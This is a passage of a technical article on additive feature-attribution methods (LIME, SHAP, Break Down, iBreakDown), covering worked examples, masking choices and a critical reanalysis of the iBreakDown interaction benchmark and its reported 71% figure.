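# How often additive explanations of single predictions mislead: benchmark studies across datasets and model families

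## Additive explanations and the ways they can mislead

An additive explanation splits one prediction of a machine-learning model into a sum of contributions, one for each input feature. Suppose a bank has trained a model on past loans to estimate an applicant's risk of default from income, age and debts. The average applicant's risk is 0.10, and the model estimates 0.30 for one applicant. An additive explanation might start at 0.10, add 0.15 for the debts, add 0.08 for the income and subtract 0.03 for the age. The applicant is the instance, the input whose prediction is being explained, and each of the three contributions is the attribution of one feature. Analysts use these explanations because the most accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are usually too complicated to read directly.

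Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the idea its standard form. Let S be the set of features that an instance keeps while the rest drop out. An additive explanation is then the function

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S,

where φ₀ is a starting value and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. With every feature in S, g(S) should equal the model's prediction, or at least come close. With fewer features in S, g(S) amounts to a forecast of what the model would return without the missing ones.

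In g, a feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are present, but in many models a feature's effect depends on the others. High debts, for example, may raise the risk a lot for someone on a low income and hardly at all for someone on a high one. The part of the output that depends on debts and income jointly, and that no sum of separate terms can reproduce, is called an interaction. The part that depends on one feature alone is that feature's main effect. The additive form loses nothing when a model has only main effects. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that one widely used kind of additive explanation recovers the separate terms of such a model, even when the features are correlated. When a model contains interactions, an additive explanation must drop them or fold them into the single-feature numbers,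 and readers can't tell from the explanation alone that this has happened. Several research groups have tried to measure how often such explanations mislead, but their rates differ widely, partly because they don't all define "mislead" the same way.

### How three methods get their numbers

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a model near the instance with a linear function. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that can be queried. LIME makes many variants of the instance by removing random subsets of its features, and runs the model on each. It weights each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the instance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so closer variants count more. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of features, then finds the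 linear function of their present-or-absent indicators that minimises the weighted squared error. The coefficients are the attributions, and they need not sum exactly to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the instance may have no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring the fit on the variants and showing the result to the user.

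Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's joint payoff among its members. Here the features are the members. Put them in some order, start with none, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i goes in. Then do the same for every other order and take the average. Write v(S) for the model's output when the instance keeps only the features in S; the rule v is the value function. With d features,

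φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

summed over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Along any one order the changes add up to the full distance from v(no features) to v(all features), so their averages do too. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d subsets, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put that generally out of reach beyond 20 features. Practical tools therefore sample, or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

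SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for the Shapley values of a model's expected output. They justified it with a uniqueness theorem, arguing that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must sum to the prediction. A feature missing from the instance must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, corrects their proof where necessary and derives uniqueness from a slightly different set of conditions that includes a restricted form of symmetry between features. No condition in either version requires g(S) to match v(S) when S leaves out some of the instance's features, so uniqueness is no evidence that the explanation forecasts the model well.

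Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted linear fit, so SHAP resembles LIME but uses different weights. Lundberg and Lee's weights are infinite when all features are present and when none are, so the fit has to pass through both of those points. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that, contrary to popular belief, Shapley values don't approximate the model in the neighbourhood of the instance. They depend on the instance and on the values that replace removed features, which may be far from the instance.

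Break Down adds features in a single order. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, choose that order greedily. The "step-up" version starts from the average prediction over the data and fixes the feature that moves the average furthest. It then looks for the next such feature with the first still fixed, and continues until it reaches the prediction for the instance. Each attribution is the change at one step. The "step-down" version starts from the full instance and releases features, least consequential first. Staniak and Biecek concede that additive attributions lose some information about a non-additive model, but they find a single path easier to interpret than an average over all paths. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, proved that a feature's Shapley value is the average of its Break Down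 contributions over all possible orders. For an additive model, every order gives the same attributions. If two orders disagree, features interact, or the averages that Break Down uses reflect correlations in the data.

### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with an input missing, so each of these methods has to replace the inputs it removes, which is called masking. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods based on removal. The replacements these methods use include zeros, gray pixels, blurring, the output of a generative model, and draws from the data. Language-model studies often use a special mask token. The choice of replacement determines the value function, and therefore what every attribution means.

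For tabular data, the main dispute is how to draw replacement values. Marginal replacement draws them from the data regardless of the kept features, so v(S) is the average output when the kept features have the instance's values and the others come from random rows. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the kept features, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where f is the model. If the instance keeps an age of 22 and loses its years of employment, marginal replacement will sometimes fill in 30 years, but conditional replacement won't. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, which makes the replacement marginal. Covert and colleagues note that marginal replacement is the default in the SHAP software. LIME for tables always draws the replacement from a different category or range than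 the original value.

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement can change which features get credit for a prediction. Suppose a model returns its first feature and ignores its second, and the two features are always equal in the data, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. At the instance (1,1), the prediction is 1 and the starting value is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. Marginal replacement gives all of it to the first feature. Conditional replacement gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores the second, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

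In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features the model uses, while marginal replacement gave it none. They argue that the two versions suit different purposes. When they let hypothetical loan applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, marginal attributions lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more than conditional ones did. Conditional attributions were better at recovering 40 causal genes planted among 1,000.

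Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the axioms of probability, while *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls it fundamentally flawed for correlated features because it presents correlations as causal effects. The argument of Chen and colleagues supports using marginal replacement or a fixed baseline to study faithfulness, which is the match between an explanation and what the model does. But both methods give the model combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, such as the 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for these may be of little interest. A benchmark that computes attributions under one replacement rule and tests them under another will also record failures unrelated to additivity.

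### Two features, worked through

To score the forecasts in g(S), one can run the model on every masked version of the instance and see how much of the variation g reproduces. This is R² over masks:

R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − g(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²,

with both sums over all 2^d subsets and v̄ the average of v over them. A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and negative values mean worse than that. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this definition for language models and estimate it from 10,000 random masks per text. All subsets count equally. With many features a typical subset keeps about half of them, so the score mostly tests forecasts some distance from the instance, whereas LIME's weights favour variants close to it.

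Suppose a model has two binary features and returns 1 only when both are 1 (logical AND). The instance to explain is (1,1), and removing a feature sets it to 0. Adding one feature to the baseline (0,0) leaves the output at 0, and adding the other then raises it to 1. Break Down therefore assigns 0 to the feature added first and 1 to the feature added second. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each feature gets 0.5. These values correctly sum to 1 for the full instance, but with one feature removed, the explanation predicts 0.5 while the model returns 0.

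The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When both features are 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline, adding the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second returns it to 0. Each feature contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0, even though removing either feature from the instance changes the output from 0 to 1.

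| Features kept | AND: model | AND: Shapley sum | AND: best additive fit | XOR: model | XOR: Shapley sum | XOR: best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R² over the four masks | | 1/3 | 2/3 | | −1 | 0 |

For AND, the squared errors of the Shapley sum total 0.5 against a total variation of 0.75, so R² is 1/3. The best additive fit reaches 2/3 with the same attributions, 0.5 and 0.5, by changing the starting value from 0 to −0.25. However, it no longer matches the prediction at the instance, where it returns 0.75 instead of 1. A low R² for Shapley values is therefore partly a result of requiring the numbers to add up to the prediction. For XOR, no choice of attributions helps, because the best additive function is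 a constant 0.5.

Gosiewska and Biecek calculate the interaction between two features as v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none). This is 1 for AND, where both main effects are 0, and −2 for XOR, where both main effects are 1. Shapley values split this interaction equally between the two features. Each feature in the XOR explanation therefore gets a main effect of 1 plus half the interaction, −1, for a total of 0, the same value as a feature that does nothing.

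Even the amount of interaction depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey analyze the product of two features, which is AND for binary inputs, and move the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0). The first feature then has the same value in the baseline as in the instance, so removing it changes nothing, and the Shapley values become 0 and 1. The additive explanation is now correct on all four masks, with an R² of 1, although the model and the prediction have not changed.

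Words in real text can interact much like the inputs to AND. In a review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that leave out interactions assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". Kang and colleagues point out that masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative.

### Five kinds of failure

The weakest criterion for calling an additive explanation misleading is that it omits an interaction. A study can check for this by searching for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, or by splitting the model into main effects and interactions with a technique such as functional ANOVA. Strictly speaking, this tests the model rather than the explanation. Every additive explanation of a model with interactions fails, whether the omitted part is most of the prediction or a negligible share of it, so the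 share of explanations a study counts as misleading depends on how large an interaction must be to count.

A wrong forecast of how the model responds to a change does more direct harm, because people act on such forecasts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit. XOR shows why that inference is unsafe. The paper's theorem covers any method, including SHAP, whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average and which treats each feature of an additive model separately. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, a user of these attributions cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising a feature raises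 the output, or whether the feature affects the output at all. This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, and how often trained models come near that worst case is an empirical question. For a specific question about a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and querying the model.

The signs and rankings of contributions can also be wrong. Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on data about the Titanic's passengers. They then explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 0.964 chance of survival.

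| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down, class before age | Break Down, age before class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

LIME's coefficients express only relative importance, so its disagreement with the others is the weakest evidence here. The two Break Down columns are stronger evidence because they differ only in the order of the variables. Travelling second class lowers the boy's prediction by 6.6 percentage points when class is taken before age, but raises it by 48 when age is taken first. Age and class together add 74.6 points in either order. Readers shown different columns would draw opposite conclusions about second class. To count such cases as errors, a study still needs a reference answer, such as the direction in which the output moves when only class changes. If methods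 disagree about that direction, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

Some studies check whether an explanation gives credit to a feature that cannot change the prediction. The simplest case is a feature that the model doesn't contain, such as body mass index in the mortality model. A subtler case is a feature that the model uses elsewhere but doesn't need for this instance. An example is the logical OR of two features at (1,0), with replacement values of 0 and 1 equally likely. Once the first feature is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second, yet the Shapley values are 0.375 and −0.125. The calculation is correct, because while the first feature is unknown, a 0 in the second lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contrasts Shapley values with sets of features that, once fixed, guarantee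 the prediction, and by that standard the −0.125 is an error. Whether it misleads readers depends on whether they interpret it as an average effect or as a guarantee.

The remaining approach is to build a model from a known formula, read off the true contributions and measure how far the explanation is from them. We then know what the model does, but the true contributions still depend on a convention. As Bordt and von Luxburg explain, a function with interactions can be split into single-feature and joint terms in more than one way. For AND, attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 are wrong if the true contributions are 0 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair, but exactly right if the convention divides the pair's contribution equally between the features. The R² is 1/3 in both cases.

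A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases tested, so it can be interpreted only if both the test for failure and the set of cases are specified. The two Shapley explanations for AND and XOR, with baseline (0,0), give three different rates under three tests. Both omit an interaction (100%), one has a negative R² (50%), and neither has an attribution whose sign opposes the effect of removing the feature (0%). Adding eight explanations of purely additive models lowers the first rate to 20%, though the explanations of AND and XOR are no better than before. Gosiewska and Biecek report interactions in about 71% of 5,600 explanations. That figure is how often their detector found interactions in their mix of models, not the share of explanations with a wrong sign, ranking or forecast.

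## Counting interactions in 5,600 explanations on 28 datasets

The 71% figure comes from *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, in which Gosiewska and Biecek ran an interaction detector on thousands of predictions. Their motivating example is a two-year-old Titanic passenger whose second-class ticket raised his predicted chance of survival in one Break Down order and lowered it in the other. They attribute this disagreement to an interaction between age and class that changes the predicted survival probability by 53.5 percentage points.

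The same interaction is visible in the passenger records, without any model. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a textbook chapter on the detector, gives the number of male passengers who survived:

| Male passengers | Aged 0–16 | Aged 17 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 24 of 178 (13.5%) |
| Other classes | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 328 of 1,538 (21.3%) |
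| All classes | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 319 of 1,635 (19.5%) | 352 of 1,716 (20.5%) |

The survival rate was 7 points below the male average for males in second class and 20.2 points above it for boys. Adding both differences to the male average of 20.5% gives 33.7% for boys in second class, but 91.7% of them survived. The remaining 58 points are the interaction between being a boy and being in second class. Second class went with lower survival for men and much higher survival for boys, so no single number for class can describe both groups. The evidence on these boys is limited, though, because there were only 12 of them.

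### How iBreakDown looks for interactions

One way to find such pairs is to run Break Down in many orders and see which contributions change. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so this soon becomes impractical. Gosiewska and Biecek's detector, iBreakDown, instead examines each feature and each pair of features once.

It begins with single features. As before, v(S) is the model's average output when the instance keeps only the features in S. iBreakDown fixes feature i at the instance's value and records how far the average prediction moves:

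Δᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅).

It does the same for every pair,

Δᵢⱼ = v({i, j}) − v(∅),

and subtracts the two single effects to get the interaction term:

Iᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ.

With p features, there are p single effects and p(p − 1)/2 interaction terms. iBreakDown sorts them all into one list by absolute value, largest first. Working down the list, it adds a single feature or a pair to the explanation only if none of the features involved is already there, so every feature appears exactly once, either alone or in a pair. Finally, it runs Break Down on the selected entries in this order, treating each pair as a single feature.

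The paper's equations use the notation of conditional expectations, but its pseudocode uses marginal replacement, setting column i to the instance's value in every row of the data, regardless of the other columns, and averaging the predictions. *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable attributions*, a source file of the R package that implements the method, does the same. The difference matters because Gosiewska and Biecek's explanation of their oddest result works only under conditional replacement.

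The textbook chapter works through another Titanic passenger, an eight-year-old boy in first class whose fare was 72. A random forest puts his chance of survival at 0.422, against an average of 0.235. The top of his sorted list looks like this:

| Entry | Effect | What iBreakDown does |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.270 | Adds it |
| Fare and class, interaction term | −0.231 | Adds the pair |
| Class | +0.185 | Skips it, class already used |
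| Fare and age, interaction term | −0.164 | Skips it, both already used |
| Fare | +0.143 | Skips it, fare already used |
| Gender | −0.125 | Adds it |
| Age and class, interaction term | −0.100 | Skips it, both already used |

Fare and class interact because a fare of 72 was high for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class. Class alone would raise the average prediction by 0.185 and fare alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098.

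In the finished explanation, the bar for fare and class shows +0.039, the joint effect of the two features once age is fixed. The interaction term of −0.231 is not shown. Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that iBreakDown merges main effects and interactions into one value, and they list separating them as future work. They also leave open whether readers understand such explanations better than additive ones. The interactions iBreakDown finds are specific to one prediction rather than to the model as a whole. For a 47-year-old man in first class with a fare of 25, the same forest produces a different pair, fare and port of embarkation.

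### Which interactions it counts

iBreakDown goes down the sorted list and skips any pair containing a feature it has already used. A pair therefore counts only if its interaction term is larger than both single effects and neither feature already belongs to a stronger pair. For the eight-year-old, the interaction between fare and age (0.164) is larger than the effect of fare (0.143) but smaller than the effect of age (0.270), so it does not count.

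iBreakDown has a strict threshold for reporting an interaction. If two features each raise the prediction by 0.10 on their own, an additive explanation gives them a joint effect of 0.20. iBreakDown reports an interaction only if the actual joint effect is above 0.30 or below 0.10. It would therefore treat a joint effect of 0.29 as additive, even though the single effects add up to almost a third less.

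Logical functions make the gap clearer. For AND with baseline (0,0) and instance (1,1), both single effects are 0 and the interaction term is 1, so iBreakDown counts the pair. For OR with the same baseline and instance, each feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and so do both together. The interaction term is −1, as large as for AND, but iBreakDown doesn't count the pair because the term is no larger than the single effects. The Shapley explanation is no better for OR than for AND. It gives each feature 0.5, so it predicts 0.5 when one is missing, where the model returns 1, and its R² over masks is again 1/3.

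One of the benchmark's own datasets shows the same blind spot. The three MONK's problems are artificial datasets with published labelling rules. In the third, apart from a minor extra clause and some noise, the label is 1 when the fifth attribute is not 4 and the second is not 3. These conditions hold in three quarters and two thirds of cases, respectively. For an instance that meets both, fixing the fifth attribute raises the average label from 0.50 to 0.67, fixing the second raises it to 0.75, and fixing both raises it to 1. The single effects are therefore 0.17 and 0.25, and the interaction term is only 0.08. iBreakDown found no interaction in any of the 200 explanations for this dataset. In the first MONK's problem, the label depends on whether the first two attributes are equal, so neither has any effect alone. iBreakDown found an interaction in all 150 explanations of non-additive models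 for that dataset.

The rule can also be too lenient, because it sets no minimum size for an interaction. A pair of features with single effects of 0.001 and an interaction of 0.002 counts as much as the boy's age and class, even if the pair contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Measures of interaction strength, which express interactions as a share of the output, don't have this problem. The textbook chapter adds that iBreakDown uses no significance test, so it may make errors on small datasets. iBreakDown also examines only pairs, so it can miss interactions that appear only when three or more features change together.

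Users can loosen the rule with interaction_preference, a setting in the package's source file for the detector, *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*. The setting multiplies every interaction term before the sorting, and its default is 1. At 2, a pair counts as an interaction if its interaction term is more than half as large as the bigger single effect. The file's example uses 500, so a five-hundredth is enough. Gosiewska and Biecek's description of the benchmark doesn't give the value they used, but their tables suggest that it was close to the default. At any setting above 3, many instances of the third MONK's problem would have shown an interaction if the models had learned that problem's rule.

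### The benchmark and its tables

The first version of *iBreakDown* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) presented the method and the Titanic case without a benchmark. A revision in November 2019 added one. Gosiewska and Biecek selected 28 datasets with two classes, no missing values and fewer than 100 features from OpenML100, a public collection of classification problems. The datasets include spam filtering, bank marketing, software defects, credit risk and a few artificial puzzles.

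On each dataset they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The three boosted models had maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. A tree of depth 1 uses a single feature, so a sum of such trees has only main effects. Depth 2 allows interactions between two features, and depth 3 allows interactions among three. The depth-1 models thus serve as a control group, in which a detector should find no interactions.

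Gosiewska and Biecek then explained 50 instances per model with iBreakDown, which makes 50 × 28 × 4 = 5,600 explanations. Their tables show, for each dataset and model, how many of the 50 contained no interaction, one, two, three, or four or more. Adding up the rows gives these totals:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share of 1,400 | With two or more | Datasets with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
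| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 14.6% | 107 | 8 of 28 |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33.3% | 83 | 23 of 28 |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46.4% | 260 | 25 of 28 |
| Random forest | 715 | 51.1% | 248 | 26 of 28 |
| All | 2,036 | 36.4% (of 5,600) | 698 | 82 of 112 dataset–model pairs |

Gosiewska and Biecek write that iBreakDown detects more interactions in models that allow more complex ones, and the totals bear this out. Individual datasets are less regular. Going from depth 2 to depth 3 increased the number of explanations with interactions on 16 datasets, reduced it on 5 and left it unchanged on 7. The model family can matter as much as the dataset, as these counts out of 50 show:

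| Dataset | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monks-problems-1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| monks-problems-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kc1 (software defects) | 0 | 29 | 40 | 0 |
| wdbc (breast cancer) | 42 | 49 | 50 | 14 |
| MagicTelescope | 0 | 0 | 50 | 24 |
| spambase | 50 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| electricity | 50 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| bank-marketing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 39 |

On kc1, 40 of 50 explanations contain an interaction when the model is a depth-3 boosted ensemble, and none do when it is a random forest. Anyone calling additive explanations unsafe on this dataset would therefore need to specify the model.

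Explanations of the same model also tend to be alike in whether they contain an interaction. In 30 of the 112 dataset–model pairs, none of the 50 explanations contained one, and in 13 pairs all of them did. For estimating how common interactions are in general, the sample is therefore closer to 112 models on 28 datasets than to 5,600 independent cases.

### The 71% does not match the tables

Gosiewska and Biecek write that "about 71%" of the explanations in the benchmark contain interactions, but the share in their tables is 36.4%. Leaving out the additive models raises it to 43.6% (1,831 of 4,200), and even for random forests, the family with the most interactions, it is only 51.1%. The paper's conclusion that iBreakDown detected interactions in the majority of explanations is also wrong according to these tables.

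The 71% figure may be a share of dataset–model pairs. In 82 of the 112 pairs, or 73.2%, at least one of the 50 explanations contained an interaction, and 80 pairs would have given 71.4%. If so, the figure supports a much weaker claim than the one in the text, because a pair counts even if only one of its 50 explanations contains an interaction. Or someone may have divided the number of interactions by the number of explanations. Explanations with one, two or three interactions contain 2,503 interactions in total, so the ratio would be 0.71 if the 169 explanations in the "four or more" column averaged between eight and nine each. The tables can't confirm either possibility.

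The paper's version history doesn't show where the percentage came from. The November 2019 version has the same counts but no percentage, only the statement that "many" explanations contain interactions. The percentage first appears in the third version, of May 2020, and Gosiewska and Biecek have posted no revision or correction since. The overall rate to cite from this benchmark is 36.4%, but the separate rates for the four kinds of model are better to cite because the overall rate depends on the decision to make a quarter of the models additive.

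### Why additive models appeared to have interactions

iBreakDown reported interactions in 205 explanations of the control group, depth-1 models that have no interactions by construction. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data, but correlations cannot produce this result in the algorithm they describe.

Suppose the model's output is a sum of single-feature terms, f(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ). Setting feature i to the instance's value xᵢ* in every row changes only the i-th term, so

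Δᵢ = hᵢ(xᵢ*) − (average of hᵢ over the data).

Setting features i and j together changes only those two terms, so Δᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ and the interaction term is zero for every pair and every instance. This holds regardless of how the features vary together, because the calculation averages each term separately.

Under conditional replacement, correlations could produce interaction terms even when the function is a plain sum. One example is f = x₁ + x₂, where the two features are always equal in the data, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The average output is 1. If either feature is known to be 1, the other must be too, so the conditional average rises to 2. Knowing both also gives 2. Each single effect is 1 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Gosiewska and Biecek's explanation therefore fits the equations in their paper, but not the procedure they ran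 if it followed their pseudocode.

All four models for a dataset share the same data, and hence the same correlations. Correlations alone therefore can't explain why, on spambase, iBreakDown found four or more interactions in every explanation of the depth-1 model and none in any explanation of the depth-2 model.

A better candidate is the scale of the output. A boosted classifier usually adds up its trees on the log-odds scale, where a score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). A depth-1 model is additive in log-odds, but the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is S-shaped, so the same model is not additive in probabilities. Suppose the baseline score is −4 and each of two features adds 3:

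| Features set to the instance's values | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
| Either one | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

In log-odds, the single effects are 3 and 3, the joint effect is 6, and the interaction term is 0. In probabilities, each feature alone adds 0.251 and both together add 0.863, so the interaction term is 0.361. Because that term exceeds both single effects, iBreakDown reports an interaction.

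Most cases are milder. If the baseline score is 0 and each feature adds 1, each feature alone raises the probability by 0.231 and the interaction term is −0.081, which is too small to count under iBreakDown's rule. With one fixed baseline, the S-shaped curve can satisfy the rule only when two features push the score in the same direction, from a flat end of the curve into its steep middle. Flattening at the far end never satisfies the rule, because two pushes in the same direction move the probability at least as far as either one alone. These interactions should therefore be most common where a model starts from a very low or very high probability and makes confident predictions in the other direction.

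Probability and log-odds are both valid scales. A loan officer who thinks in probabilities needs to know that the second risk factor matters far more than the first. But the interaction comes from the choice of units, and an additive explanation of the same prediction in log-odds would be exactly right.

The tables suggest that Gosiewska and Biecek explained probabilities, although they don't state this in the paper and refer readers to a code repository for the experiments. The released package doesn't settle the question, because it explains whatever number the user's prediction function returns. Of the 205 unexpected detections, 55 are spread over five datasets (42 of them on wdbc), and on each of these iBreakDown found an interaction in some instances but not in others. If the explanations had been on the log-odds scale, the interaction terms of an additive model would have been zero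 for every instance.

The other 150 detections come from spambase, electricity and bank-marketing, where all 50 explanations of each dataset's depth-1 model contained an interaction. Each explanation for electricity contained exactly one, and each for the other two datasets contained four or more. These detections look different from the rest because an S-shaped curve would more naturally give results that vary with the instance.

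Rounding error in the released code is a possible cause. The code averages predictions with the R function colMeans after changing a single feature, but with mean for the baseline and after changing a pair. The two functions can give results that differ in the last stored digit. Suppose a model never uses features i and j, so changing them doesn't affect its predictions. Both single effects should be 0, but if the two functions differ by a tiny amount ε, each comes out as ε. The joint effect is exactly 0 because it is computed with the same function as the baseline. The interaction term is then 0 − ε − ε = −2ε, which is twice the size of either single effect, so iBreakDown reports an interaction between two features that the model ignores. This would happen for every instance, and a model with many unused features would show many such pairs.

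This matches the pattern on the three datasets and on MagicTelescope, where all 50 explanations of the depth-3 model contain four or more interactions while those of the depth-1 and depth-2 models contain none. It remains a conjecture, because the package was still changing (its publisher, ModelOriented, released version 1.0 in February 2020, after the tables first appeared) and the benchmark may have used different code. An easy test would be to check whether the reported pairs consist of features that the model never uses. Without these four models, the overall share falls from 36.4% to 34.0% (1,836 of 5,400), and the share for depth-1 models from 14.6% to 4.4% (55 of 1,250).

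### Whether SHAP or LIME misled in these cases

Gosiewska and Biecek conclude from the benchmark that additive explanations "were not reliable enough", but the benchmark contains only iBreakDown explanations. Their comparison of SHAP and LIME used the Titanic passenger, not the 5,600 instances.

A detected interaction is also a poor guide to how badly a SHAP explanation misleads. In the log-odds example, the Shapley values in probabilities are 0.431 for each feature. The additive forecast with one feature missing is 0.449, while the model returns 0.269. The error is sizeable, but both signs are right and the R² over masks is 0.84. iBreakDown flags this example and XOR, where the R² is −1, but not OR, where it is 1/3. The flagged group therefore contains both the best and the worst of the three explanations, and the unflagged explanation is poor. If rounding error did produce some of the detections,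 the SHAP explanations in those cases might have been perfectly accurate.

In the first version of the paper, Gosiewska and Biecek proposed a tool that addresses the question more directly. It runs Break Down on the same prediction with different random feature orders and plots the range of each feature's contribution. A wide range means the contribution depends heavily on the order, and a range that includes both positive and negative values means that even its sign does. They demonstrated the tool with 100 orders for one Titanic passenger. Applying it to the 5,600 instances would have shown how often the sign of a contribution depends on the order and how much contributions vary, but the benchmark's tables record only the number of interactions.

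## How much interaction fitted models contain

The 28-dataset benchmark counted interactions without recording their size, but size determines how far an additive explanation can go wrong. Take one instance, and let f_T be what the features in a set T contribute jointly, beyond anything that smaller groups of them contribute. Bordt and von Luxburg show that v(S), the model's output when only the features in S remain, is the sum of f_T over every T inside S. They also show that Shapley values divide each f_T equally among the members of T. Subtracting one from the other gives the error in the explanation's forecast:

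g(S) − v(S) = Σ f_T × |S ∩ T| / |T|,

summed over the sets T that S keeps only in part. A single feature is either kept or removed, so main effects never enter this sum. For AND with one feature kept, half of the pair remains and the pair's contribution is 1, which gives the error of 0.5 found earlier.

An additive explanation can therefore lose only the model's interactions, at least under marginal replacement or a fixed baseline. The failure rate in a benchmark thus depends largely on which datasets and models were chosen. None of the forecasts would be wrong if every model were additive, and almost all would be wrong if the benchmark were built from puzzles like XOR.

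### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) makes this split for a whole model:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the model's average output. The main effect fᵢ is the average output with feature i fixed, minus f₀. The pair term fᵢⱼ is the average output with both features fixed, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Terms for larger groups follow the same pattern. With p features there are 2^p terms. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that interactions usually weaken quickly as they involve more features, so analysts often stop at pairs.

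Here is the split for AND when each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other:

| Input | Output | Average | First feature | Second feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each of the last three columns has a variance of 1/16. These add up to the output's variance of 3/16 because the features are independent, which makes the terms uncorrelated. The variance share of main effects is therefore 2/3.

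The share of variance due to main effects depends on the data as well as the formula. If each feature is independently 1 with probability q, the main effects of AND have a share of 2q/(1 + q), which is 95% at q = 0.9 and 18% at q = 0.1. But the additive explanation of (1,1) against the baseline (0,0) fits equally poorly at every q, with an R² over masks of 1/3. A variance share describes a model on average over a dataset, so it is only a rough guide to any one explanation.

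### What correlation does to the split

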